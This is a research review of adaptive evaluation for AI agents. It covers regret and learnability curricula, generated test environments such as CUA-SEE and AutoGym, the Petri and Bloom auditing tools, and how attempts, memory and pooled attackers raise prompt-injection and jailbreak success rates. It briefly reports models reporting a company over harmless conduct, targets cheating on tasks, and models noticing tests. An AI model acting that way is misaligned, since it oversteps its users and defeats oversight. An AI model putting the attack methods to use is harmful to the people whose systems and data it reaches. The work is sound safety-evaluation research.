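Choosing scenarios with high regret is useful as long as the agent can reduce that regret, but sometimes it can't. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent can't see which. The agent gets 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average and an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and practice can't reduce it. Ordinary mazes pay at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. The paper calls this regret stagnation.

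One demonstration used a game of 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The designer could show the agent the answer or hide it, and hidden games had ten times the reward. Training with replay and exact regret concentrated almost entirely on the hidden games, where an agent can only guess. The resulting agent did poorly even when it could see the answer.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the scenarios with the highest regret. It then sets those aside, along with any that look identical to the agent, and looks for the highest-regret scenarios among the rest while keeping the behaviour already learned. Its agents guessed just as well on hidden games and were always right on visible ones. Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and note that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical methods estimate regret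 poorly.

An office assistant could face the same problem. Suppose two mailboxes contain identical messages about a supplier's new bank details, and the assistant has no way to check them. The supplier wrote the first, so the assistant should comply, but an attacker wrote the second, so it should refuse. If the assistant complies with probability x, it passes the first case with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. A reference given the senders' identities passes both, so the larger of the assistant's two regrets is always at least 0.5. A tester who follows the regret rule would keep returning to this pair and never reach an attack that the assistant falls for 40% of the time.

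### Sampling for learnability

Regret also has to be estimated, since the best possible agent for each scenario is rarely available. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent always failed to levels it always solved. One estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often got high priority. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its own reward poorly when it sees little of its surroundings, and both estimates rely on those predictions.

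Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success directly. By default it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The agent then trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and the algorithm rebuilds the collection at regular intervals. The formula makes sense when only success earns a reward, because p is the chance that the agent experiences a success it can learn from and 1 − p is how much it can still improve.

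Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability were more robust than those trained with random sampling or replay in all four environments. The regret rule also did well when Rutherford and colleagues could apply it exactly. In single-robot navigation, ranking only the solvable levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, matched Sampling for Learnability. The same ranking did poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because it is then the same as the worst-case rule.

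Researchers have since pursued both rules. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which suggests using the variance of the reward when results are graded. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) kept regret but proposed a better way to estimate it, which identified challenging levels more reliably than earlier estimates did.

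### Regret and success bands for language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts PAIRED's idea to language models without training an antagonist. One model writes a task as a program, along with a hint that must not contain the answer. The same model then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference in average reward is the estimated regret. If the hint doesn't help, the task is either too easy or too hard even with the hint.

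The designer's reward gives this regret a weight of 0.4 and a target band a weight of 0.6. The band term is highest when the model succeeds on 40% to 60% of attempts, and it falls as the success rate moves away from that range. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way raised its average on eight benchmarks by 8.1 points, compared with 5.7 points for a reward based on how far the success rate departed from its recent average. Because the better reward combined regret with a band, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The regret estimate was negative for long stretches with the two smaller models, which means hints often made them do worse.

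*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) offers evidence that filtering scenarios by success rate is useful. It describes a system that generates environments aimed at a navigation agent's known weaknesses. Matching a weakness wasn't enough to make a scenario useful for training, so the system also ran the agent on each candidate and kept those of intermediate difficulty.

Such a filter needs many runs per task to be reliable. *AutoGym* (2026) uses eight runs per task to describe difficulty. If a task's true success rate is exactly 50%, the observed rate over eight runs will fall between 40% and 60% only 27% of the time, because four passes is the only result in that range. With 64 runs, the figure is about 90%.

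### A comparison on driving scenarios

Most of these experiments used mazes and small games. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) tested the rules on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One policy drove all the controlled vehicles in a scene, so its difficulty also depended on what the policy had already learned. Koprulu and colleagues trained the policy on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, with two billion steps on each set.

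One study compared random sampling with four fixed heuristics and seven versions of Prioritized Level Replay. The heuristics favoured scenes with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast vehicles or vehicles far apart. To score a scene, three of the replay versions used estimates of regret, two used learnability, and two used the distance between the policy's driving and the recorded human driving.

With 1,000 training scenes, replay reached a 99% success rate on test scenes a billion steps earlier than random sampling and took 77% less time. Choosing the next scenes added only about 1% to the running time. With 10,000 scenes, the better replay versions needed over 55% fewer steps than random sampling to reach 99%, and with 80,000 the learnability version needed 72% fewer, but no scoring rule was best at every size. The heuristic that favoured crowded scenes was clearly slower than replay with 1,000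 scenes but did as well with 80,000.

These are large gains in training speed, but the 99% comes from an easy test. Waymo withholds most of each test recording, so the goals in the test scenes were only about one second of driving away. Koprulu and colleagues also trained each method only three times on the smaller sets and twice on the largest.

The regret rule favoured scenes with more vehicles than average, while the learnability rule moved towards scenes with few. Learnability did this because the study measured p as the share of vehicles in a scene that reached their goals. If one of two vehicles fails, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but if one of 40 fails, it is about 0.02. A tester who used this score would mostly see quiet roads, for reasons that have little to do with how well the policy drives.

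The curricula also made the policy's driving less like human driving. In a standard comparison with recorded traffic, the randomly trained policy scored 0.689 for realism, compared with 0.657 for the best replay version and 0.628 for learnability. The reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Even the replay versions that chose scenes by their distance from human driving didn't make the policy drive more like people, because they left the reward unchanged.

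### The same rules in a test

During training, a scenario ranks lower once the agent learns it. An agent under test doesn't learn, so its success rates don't change and each rule would choose the same mailbox at every step: A for the worst-case rule, B for the regret rule and C for the learnability rule. A tester therefore has to run the chosen mailbox a set number of times, record the result and then remove that mailbox, preferably along with its near copies.

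Under random sampling, the average score estimates the agent's success rate on the scenarios the generator produces. It is also a fair estimate of the success rate in real use only if the generator produces scenarios about as often as they occur in real use. Rare scenarios mostly go untested. A scenario that the generator produces once in 10,000 draws, on average, has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws.

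Under the worst-case rule, an agent's score is its lowest success rate on any scenario the search has found. The agent may do worse on a scenario the search missed, and the score doesn't show how common such failures are. If the lowest-scoring scenario is unsolvable, as mailbox A is, the score doesn't measure the agent's ability.

Regret measures the gap between two agents, so it can rise when the tester switches to a better reference agent, even if the agent under test hasn't changed. It also misses weaknesses that both agents share. If a forged message fools every existing assistant, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible task. That is acceptable in training, but a security tester needs to find this message because a real attacker would use it.

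When scenarios are chosen by learnability or a target band, the pass rate means little, as in computerised adaptive testing. The useful result is the set of scenarios that the agent passes about half the time. Scenarios that it always fails or almost always passes get no further testing. Learnability also gives the same score to an attack that works 5% of the time and one that works 95% of the time, although the second is a much more serious finding.

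Rutherford and colleagues combined random sampling with the worst-case rule to test their own agents. They drew 10,000 random levels, checked that each was solvable and ran the agent ten times on each. They took the α% of levels with the lowest success rates, reran the agent on them and reported only the new results. In single-robot navigation, all the training methods had similar averages over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability was clearly better on the worst levels.

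The second set of runs corrects for bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level. After ten runs on each of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% will have an average success rate of about 58% by chance. Running those levels again brings the figure back to about 90%. An adaptive evaluator that picks out an assistant's worst mailboxes also needs to measure the success rate on them using only new runs.

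## Using language models to write harder scenarios and check them

A language model can write a convincing inbox, a task and a forged message to test an agent, but the task may be impossible. A program that generates mazes can also check whether each maze has a way through, but nobody has an equivalent program for inboxes. Systems that write agent tests therefore need other ways to check them.

### How CUA-SEE writes a harder test

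*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which rewrites a test for computer-use agents after each round of results. These agents operate ordinary desktop programs by clicking and typing. Round 0 has 100 tasks from the older OSWorld benchmark, spread over eight programs, including the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. In each of four later rounds, GPT-5.5 writes a new version of every task and new code to score it.

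CUA-SEE bases these changes on runs by three agents, Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash. It compares their runs on each task and classifies the task as easy for all of them, hard for all of them, good at separating them, or unreliable. Using several agents makes it less likely that one agent's odd mistake will shape the whole test. Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 also take the test, but their runs are not used to change it, although GPT-5.5 writes the test.

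A new version must keep the old task's central demand and add something measurable. It can be harder, use a software feature that the test hasn't covered, or both. For the office assistant, "book the meeting" might become "book the first slot that three people in different time zones have free, without moving anything". CUA-SEE rejects a new version if its outcome can't be observed or if it would take more than 85% of the 50 steps an agent is allowed.

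A separate process looks for the limits of one agent at a time. It rates tasks from 0 to 5 on seven demands, such as the precision they require or the number of items to handle. A task with two or three items to change by hand rates 2 for number of items, and one with more than twelve rates 5. The next task goes up a level after a clean pass and down a level after a clean failure. If the agent ran out of steps or failed for an unclear reason, the next task removes the likely cause. This resembles computerised adaptive testing, but the levels come from a description of the task rather than from results, so they may be wrong in the same way as other labels written in advance.

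The verifier has to change along with the task:

1. A model splits the new task into separate requirements, including things the agent must leave alone.
2. It matches each requirement to something that the program's saved state can show. If nothing can show it, CUA-SEE records a gap.
3. It keeps, changes or removes each of the old checks and adds new ones.
4. A second model, working separately, produces a correctly finished state. The checks must reject the starting state and accept the finished one, and each check must also reject an example that breaks its own requirement.
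5. The two models review each other's work for missing requirements, trivial checks and wrong expected values.

### Harder tasks and smaller differences

Wang and colleagues report that from round 1 onward, the average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5 while the average run grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps. Round 0 used OSWorld's own verifiers, which gave each run either full marks or none, while the later verifiers gave partial credit.

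| Round | Average score | Lowest and highest agent | Gap | Tasks passed in full | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 68.0–89.0 | 21.0 | 68–89% | 19.5 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 56.0–64.8 | 8.8 | 31–41% | 27.4 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 55.1–66.6 | 11.5 | 26–37% | 32.7 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 51.6–58.9 | 7.3 | 19–32% | 37.4 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 44.0–53.6 | 9.6 | 13–19% | 39.3 |

The test also became broader, using 127 distinct software operations in round 0 and 464 in round 4.

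But the harder test separated the agents less well. If all tasks were equally difficult and their discrimination had stayed the same, the logistic model predicts that a gap between 68% and 89% would widen to about 32 points once the average fell to 50%. The gap in round 4 was 9.6 points. Most of the narrowing happened between rounds 0 and 1, when the scoring also changed. Partial credit may therefore explain some of the narrowing, but not all of it, because the gap in tasks passed in full also shrank, from 21 points to 10 and eventually to 6. With 100 tasks per agent, a gap of 21 points is about 3.7 standard errors and a gap of 6 points is about 1.2. A task-by-task comparison would be somewhat more sensitive, since all the agents faced the same tasks.

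The choice of agents may also have contributed. The three agents that supplied the evidence had the highest scores in round 0, so the generator targeted scenarios that were hard for them. By round 4 their scores had fallen by 33 points on average, compared with 25 for the other two. However, high scorers have further to fall, and both groups fell by about 13 points after round 1.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the narrower spread but point to a measure of informativeness that rose by 20.8 points to 69.7. This measure is the average over tasks of 4p(1 − p), where p is the mean score of the five agents, on a scale of 0 to 100. Like learnability, it leaves out discrimination, so a task on which all five agents get exactly half marks receives the maximum even though it doesn't show which agent is better. They also found that agents swapped places by 20 to 37 points within individual programs.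 Those results use only 7 to 18 tasks per program, so a single task can move a score by as much as 14 points.

Even the ranking of the agents depends on how partial credit is counted. In round 3, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average score but fully passed the most tasks, 32% compared with 22% for the next best agent. To rank agents, a tester should keep new tasks on which stronger agents outperform weaker ones, whatever the average score.

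### AutoGym and ProEvolve

If a model writes a hard question first and looks for the answer afterwards, it may get the answer wrong. *AutoGym* reverses the order by starting with a blueprint that sets out the facts needed for the answer, where the agent can find them and how to score the result. Then it builds a database around those facts, adds misleading records and computes the correct answer from the finished database.

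In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time. The records appear 50 to a page, so an agent that stops after the first page gets the wrong rate. The agent also has to find the 90% target in a policy table that contains an 85% target for a different measure.

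AutoGym can vary the number of reasoning steps, the amount of information missing from the question and the number of misleading records. After a round of testing, it calculates the agent's success rate for each kind of demand, such as reasoning about dates. It relaxes demands with a success rate below 0.30 and strengthens those above 0.80. This target band is much wider than SPADE's. A limit on the size of each change keeps the difficulty from swinging back and forth.

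The controls do affect difficulty. Moving them from low to medium-high settings raised the share of hard tasks, those with an average score below 0.30, from 10% to 39% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 33% to 70% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b. The gap between the two models grew, unlike the gaps in CUA-SEE, but models that differ so much in strength are easy to tell apart. People chose those settings by hand. In a test of the feedback process, AutoGym used gpt-oss-120b's past failures to write 92 tasks about dates and schedules. About 41% were of medium or high difficulty for that model, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.6. This shows AutoGym can target a known weakness, but a single adjustment can't show whether it can keep tasks difficult for an agent that improves over many rounds. Generation cost about $2 to $4 per task.

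Software can also change without becoming harder to use. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built ProEvolve to test how agents cope with such changes. It represents an online shop as a graph in which the nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer number or an order, and the edges are relations and tools that lead from one to another. Three kinds of edit change the graph:

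- Completion adds a capability, such as paying in instalments.
- Saturation adds a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything they have bought.
- Deprecation removes tools or data, leaving another route where a task needs one.

ProEvolve then updates the code, data and tests to match the graph, and builds tasks from connected parts of the graph. It produced 200 shopping environments from 50 sequences of four versions each, and 20 airline environments from five such sequences. The original environment appears to count as the first version in every sequence, which would leave 150 new shopping environments and 15 new airline environments.

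GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 77% after the shortcuts were added and 45% after the removals. After the removals, it made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Qwen3-235B had the best score of five models in the original shop (59%) and the worst after the removals (36%). The gap between the best and worst models was widest in the version with shortcuts, at 31 points, although that version was the easiest on average. The gap was 10 points after the removals, the hardest version. A test can therefore separate agents better even as it gets easier. However, each version had its own tasks, so the tasks rather than the edits may explain some of these differences.

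### Petri and Bloom

Some questions about an agent, such as whether it flatters its user, require judgement and can't be answered from a database. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, use language models to create scenarios that test for such behaviour and to judge the results. Anthropic has since combined the tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation.

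Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the roles that Petri gives to three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a short instruction and invents a situation. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. The target, which is the agent under test, sees only the conversation and its tools. After the conversation, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a set of qualities and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 of these qualities and more than 170 ready-made instructions for the auditor.

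To test the office assistant, the auditor would play the employee and write each message as the assistant opened it. If the assistant tried to send the invoices, the auditor would reply that the mail had gone out, although no mail system existed.

The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. In one example, the user is near the start of a manic episode and wants to empty his savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target has no memory of the first attempt. Petri therefore adapts within a scenario, but a target that responds safely at first may face more attempts than one that fails immediately. A Petri transcript is therefore better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens.

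*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how often the tested model shows a given behaviour. It has four stages. First, a model reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and works out what would count as an instance. It then writes scenarios that could bring the behaviour out. In the third stage, a model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and in the fourth, a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

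In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the tester puts the description in a text file and chooses how many scenarios to generate and how to vary them. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 tests. Vulnerability to prompt injection is one of the built-in behaviours. Bloom writes all the scenarios before the target responds to any, so only the conversations adapt to the target.

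To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one. The scores also depended on which model simulated the user and tools. When the behaviour was becoming more and more peppy, the instructed and ordinary models' scores differed by one point with GPT-5 in that role and by about six with the other models. A Bloom score is therefore meaningful only alongside the full configuration that produced it.

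### Impossible scenarios

A solution is the best evidence that a task is possible. CUA-SEE produces a finished state, AutoGym computes the answer from the database, and ProEvolve works through each task with the correct tools. These checks can miss practical obstacles. A finished spreadsheet shows that a correct outcome exists, but the agent may be unable to reach it by clicking and typing within 50 steps.

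Requiring a solution can also limit the test to tasks the generator can solve. AutoGym partly avoids this because hiding a fact in a database is easier than finding it. Similarly, a model that forges a supplier's message does not have to work out that the message is false.

A genuine pass by any agent proves that a task is possible, but a task that every agent fails may still be possible. This matters more as a test gets harder. In round 4 of CUA-SEE, no agent fully passed more than 19% of the tasks.

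### Ambiguous scenarios

A task is ambiguous if a reasonable person could defend a second answer. AutoGym looks for such answers in a separate validation pass, and people then confirm that the scoring matches the task's intended meaning. But a checker who knows that meaning may not notice another one.

The purchasing manager's question seems to have this problem. The intended answer covers only metals suppliers, because the fictional manager buys metals, but the question mentions only Asia-Pacific vendors. AutoGym gives the agent just the question and access to the database, so an agent that counted every supplier in the region could answer the question as written and still be marked wrong. AutoGym makes tasks harder partly by leaving more out of the question, so this risk grows with the difficulty setting. A stricter check would give several people exactly what the agent sees and compare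 their answers.

### Wrong scores

Trying a verifier on known successes and failures catches crude errors, but real runs can end in states that nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues had people judge 400 of Kimi's runs, and the verifiers' verdicts matched theirs on 84.0%. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. The reported kappa of 0.64, which corrects for chance, implies about 56% agreement by chance alone. Many of the disagreements came from requirements that the verifier didn't check or program states it couldn't fully read. Across 962 tasks the verifiers covered 92.5% of the requirements, so an agent can miss one of the remaining requirements and still get full marks. All 400 runs came from one agent, so they can't show whether the verifiers favour some agents over others.

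Errors at this rate can badly distort an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose the verifier for the office assistant is wrong in 16% of runs with a leak and 16% of runs without one. An assistant that leaks invoices in 5% of runs would appear to leak them in 0.05 × 0.84 + 0.95 × 0.16, or about 19%. A real difference of 10 points between two assistants would appear to be only 6.8 points.

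Computing the answer from the finished environment doesn't help if the environment contradicts itself. In a sample task from AutoGym, the agent must find which elementary schools are behind on required evaluations and by how much. One school's data list 24 evaluations due, 20 completed on time and a completion rate of 84.6%, but 20 out of 24 is 83.3%. In the answer key, the school misses the 85% target by 0.4 points. An agent that calculated the rate from the counts would report a shortfall of 1.7 points, outside the permitted error of 0.5. In ProEvolve, Li, Xie and colleagues attributed 51% of the failed unit-test cases they analysed to faulty tests and 10% to errors in how the tools worked.

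Researchers check a judge model by comparing its scores with human scores. The best judge for Bloom had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, but Gupta and colleagues warn that judges may be unable to tell whether code works or a task is complete. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) generated many of their 904 scenarios with Bloom and Petri and had people review them. Their judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores, but when the judge and the human raters marked which specific failures had occurred, their overlap was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct score for the wrong reason may do little harm in a static evaluation, but an adaptive generator that uses the stated reason to write its next scenario could target a weakness that the agent doesn't have.

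### Difficulty for the wrong reason

A valid task with a correct score can still be hard because of something the tester didn't want to measure. CUA-SEE's limit of 50 steps may be an example. By round 4, Qwen-3.7-Plus averaged 47.1 steps, so at most 29% of its runs can have ended within 40 steps. It may have scored low on some tasks because it worked slowly, not because it couldn't do them. When CUA-SEE estimates the limits of a single agent, it excludes runs that reached the step limit and scored zero, but the overall averages include them. Rerunning those tasks with a higher limit would show how much the limit affects scores.

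Repairing defects and retesting gives another estimate of misplaced difficulty. Before repair, 57% of AutoGym's 350 candidate tasks at the medium-high settings were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143 although there were 70 fewer tasks in total, so at least 38 tasks became easy after repair. This method misses any defects that nobody recognises.

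A tester can also change one feature of a scenario at a time, though this tests only the features that somebody thinks of changing. Anthropic did this with Petri scenarios in which a model working for a fictional company discovers wrongdoing and may report it. Of the changes tried, giving the model less freedom to act most consistently lowered the scores for whistleblowing. Some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, so their behaviour seems to have depended partly on how the story was told.

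A scenario can also be too easy because the target doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, mainly to make targets less likely to realise they were in a test. Together with rewritten instructions, the filter made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some targets missed them. Their scores for taking drastic action unprompted fell without any sign that they had become more cautious. More realistic scenarios don't always lower misconduct scores. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average rate at which its transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating on the tasks didn't change significantly.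 For the office assistant, the tester should check the log and exclude from the attack success rate any run in which the assistant didn't open the forged message.

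## What makes an adversary stronger

When the office assistant resists every forged message, an adaptive evaluator should give it a stronger attacker. There are at least five ways to do that:

- Capability: have a better model, or a more skilled person, write the messages.
- Attempts: let the attacker send 100 messages instead of one.
- Memory: show the attacker what it has already tried and how the assistant responded.
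- Knowledge of the defence: tell the attacker which filters and instructions protect the assistant.
- Access: let the attacker see or control more of the assistant's state, such as its tool calls, its private reasoning or the model's weights.

These five factors don't combine into a single scale. Suppose attacker A gets through with 20% of its messages and attacker B with 2%. A is stronger if each sends one message. But if B can send 100 independent messages, it has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. "A harder adversary" is therefore undefined until the tester states all five factors. A tester who changes several at once also can't tell which one affected the attack success rate.

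### Attempts

Researchers often count an attack as successful if any of K attempts works. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This probability rises with K even though the attack itself is no better.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number of responses allowed can reverse the ranking of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Against the small model Vicuna-7B, the DeepInception method succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one response per request. A method that revises its prompt over several rounds succeeded on 64%, but it could use up to 25 responses. When each method could use at most five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the revising method on 16%. The revising method also lost four of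 its five starting points, so having fewer responses may not explain the whole drop.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted the best of 392 responses per request, and the second counted a single response. They then sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, using a setting that makes the responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. Much of that jailbreak's apparent strength could have come from repetition, though the two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

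The formula can badly overestimate the success rate over many attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Independent attempts at a constant 4.7% would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100. One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker's messages work 1% of the time on average across 100 mailboxes. If every mailbox has the same 1% rate, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If the attack always works on one mailbox and never on the others, 100 attempts at each will break only one. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate over many attempts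 rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

The effect of extra attempts also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

### Adaptive Adversaries

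*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effects of attempts and memory. In each of its 21 scenarios, an agent (the defender) does an ordinary job while an attacker controls part of what it reads. In one scenario the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and in another it is a coding assistant whose context contains an earlier user's password. Code then checks the defender's output for a specific failure, such as revealing the password. The defender has no real tools, so a successful attack produces a forbidden output rather than a completed action.

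Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, which gave nine pairings. With five battles per pairing and scenario, there were 945 battles. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the attacker's first success. The attacker could see its earlier messages, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring code, while the defender started every round afresh. Jain and colleagues then calculated what shorter battles would have shown:

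| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as defender | GPT-5.4 as defender | Gemini 2.5 Pro as defender | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A one-round test would have found three failures instead of 108. The last five rounds before the budget ran out added 23 of the 108, so a longer test would probably have found more. Opus was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and slightly less at 15, so a published ranking of the two would depend on the number of rounds, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

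The scoring rule affects the results about as much as the last few rounds do. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for forbidden content instead of mainly checking particular fields, they counted 152 successes. With this change, Opus's failures rose from 25 to 48 and GPT-5.4's from 30 to 34. Some of the extra cases were defenders repeating text that the attacker had supplied. In an earlier abstract, Jain and colleagues gave the range at round 15 as 8.3% to 19.0%.

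Results for single scenarios are much less certain, because each pairing had only five battles. Zero successes out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 43%. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the scenarios with the largest differences, using 60 battles per defender. When the defender had a password to protect, Opus revealed it in 50% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 10% and Gemini in 5%. When the defender had to decide on a conference submission, Gemini wrongly accepted it in 43% of battles, GPT-5.4 in one battle and Opus in none. These opposite weaknesses are not visible in the overall rates. Other results based on only a few battles were misleading. As an attacker, Opus won none of its five battles against Gemini in a game-shop scenario, but won 10 of 15 in a follow-up experiment. Chance may not fully explain the difference, since the companies that host these models can change them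 between experiments.

### Memory on both sides

An attacker given 15 rounds could do better because it has more tries or because it learns from them. If every round had the first round's 0.3% success rate, 15 independent tries would succeed at most 4.7% of the time, well below the observed 11.4%. But three first-round successes are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

Jain and colleagues tested memory directly on three scenarios, with two attackers and two defenders. Attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers that couldn't see it also had 15 attempts but won none of their 36. Opus won 11 of the 13 battles and GPT-5.4 won the other two, so the value of memory may depend on how well the attacker can use it. In two of the 13, the defender approved code that the attacker had actually repaired, which arguably isn't a failure. Excluding those two still leaves 11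 wins for attackers with memory and none for those without it.

An adversary can succeed against a weaker model just by repeating a request, without remembering earlier attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unmodified. By the strictest of their three scoring methods, no request succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded at least once in 100 responses.

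The defender's memory matters too. In another experiment, Opus attacked all three models in three scenarios. Jain and colleagues varied whether the defender remembered earlier rounds, and separately whether the attacker's instructions assumed that it would:

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 31/54 (57.4%) | 17/54 (31.5%) |
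| One continuing session | 2/54 (3.7%) | 8/54 (14.8%) |

With the first set of instructions, attacks succeeded less often when the defender had a memory, by 26 percentage points. Most of the drop came from a scenario in which the defender lists action items from a meeting. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, compared with a fall from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36 in the other two scenarios combined. With the second set, attacks succeeded more often when the defender had a memory, but that difference could be due to chance.

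The attacker also gained nothing from being right about the defender's memory. Against a defender that remembered, it won eight battles with instructions that assumed the defender had memory and 17 with instructions that didn't. Perhaps the instructions that assumed memory simply led to worse attacks. The experiment doesn't show how much safer memory makes an agent in general.

### Pooled attackers and replayed attacks

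A tester can also use several attackers. For each defender, Jain and colleagues counted the distinct inputs that succeeded. The best single attacker found 15 against Opus, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini, while all three together found 25, 30 and 53. That is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, but the three attackers also fought three times as many battles.

Inputs counted as distinct if their text differed at all, and all 108 winning inputs did, so each pooled total is the sum of the three attackers' wins. If the best attacker had fought three times as many battles at the same success rate, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72 winning inputs. By this count, the tester should give the whole budget to the best attacker. Pooling still makes sense when nobody knows beforehand which attacker is best, or when the attackers find different kinds of weakness, which this count doesn't measure.

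Replaying saved attacks takes less compute than running a live attacker. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful battles, running each one three times against each model. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

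Saved attacks are useful for checking whether an update has fixed a known weakness in the office assistant, if the tester replays each one several times. If a different assistant resists these attacks, that is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how attack success depends on the capabilities of attacker and target. They first trained the attackers to stop refusing harmful work, so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability. They then tested more than 600 pairs of models on 50 harmful requests, using four automated jailbreak methods with up to 25 attempts. For each pair, they used the success rate of the best method. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

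The median relation across targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

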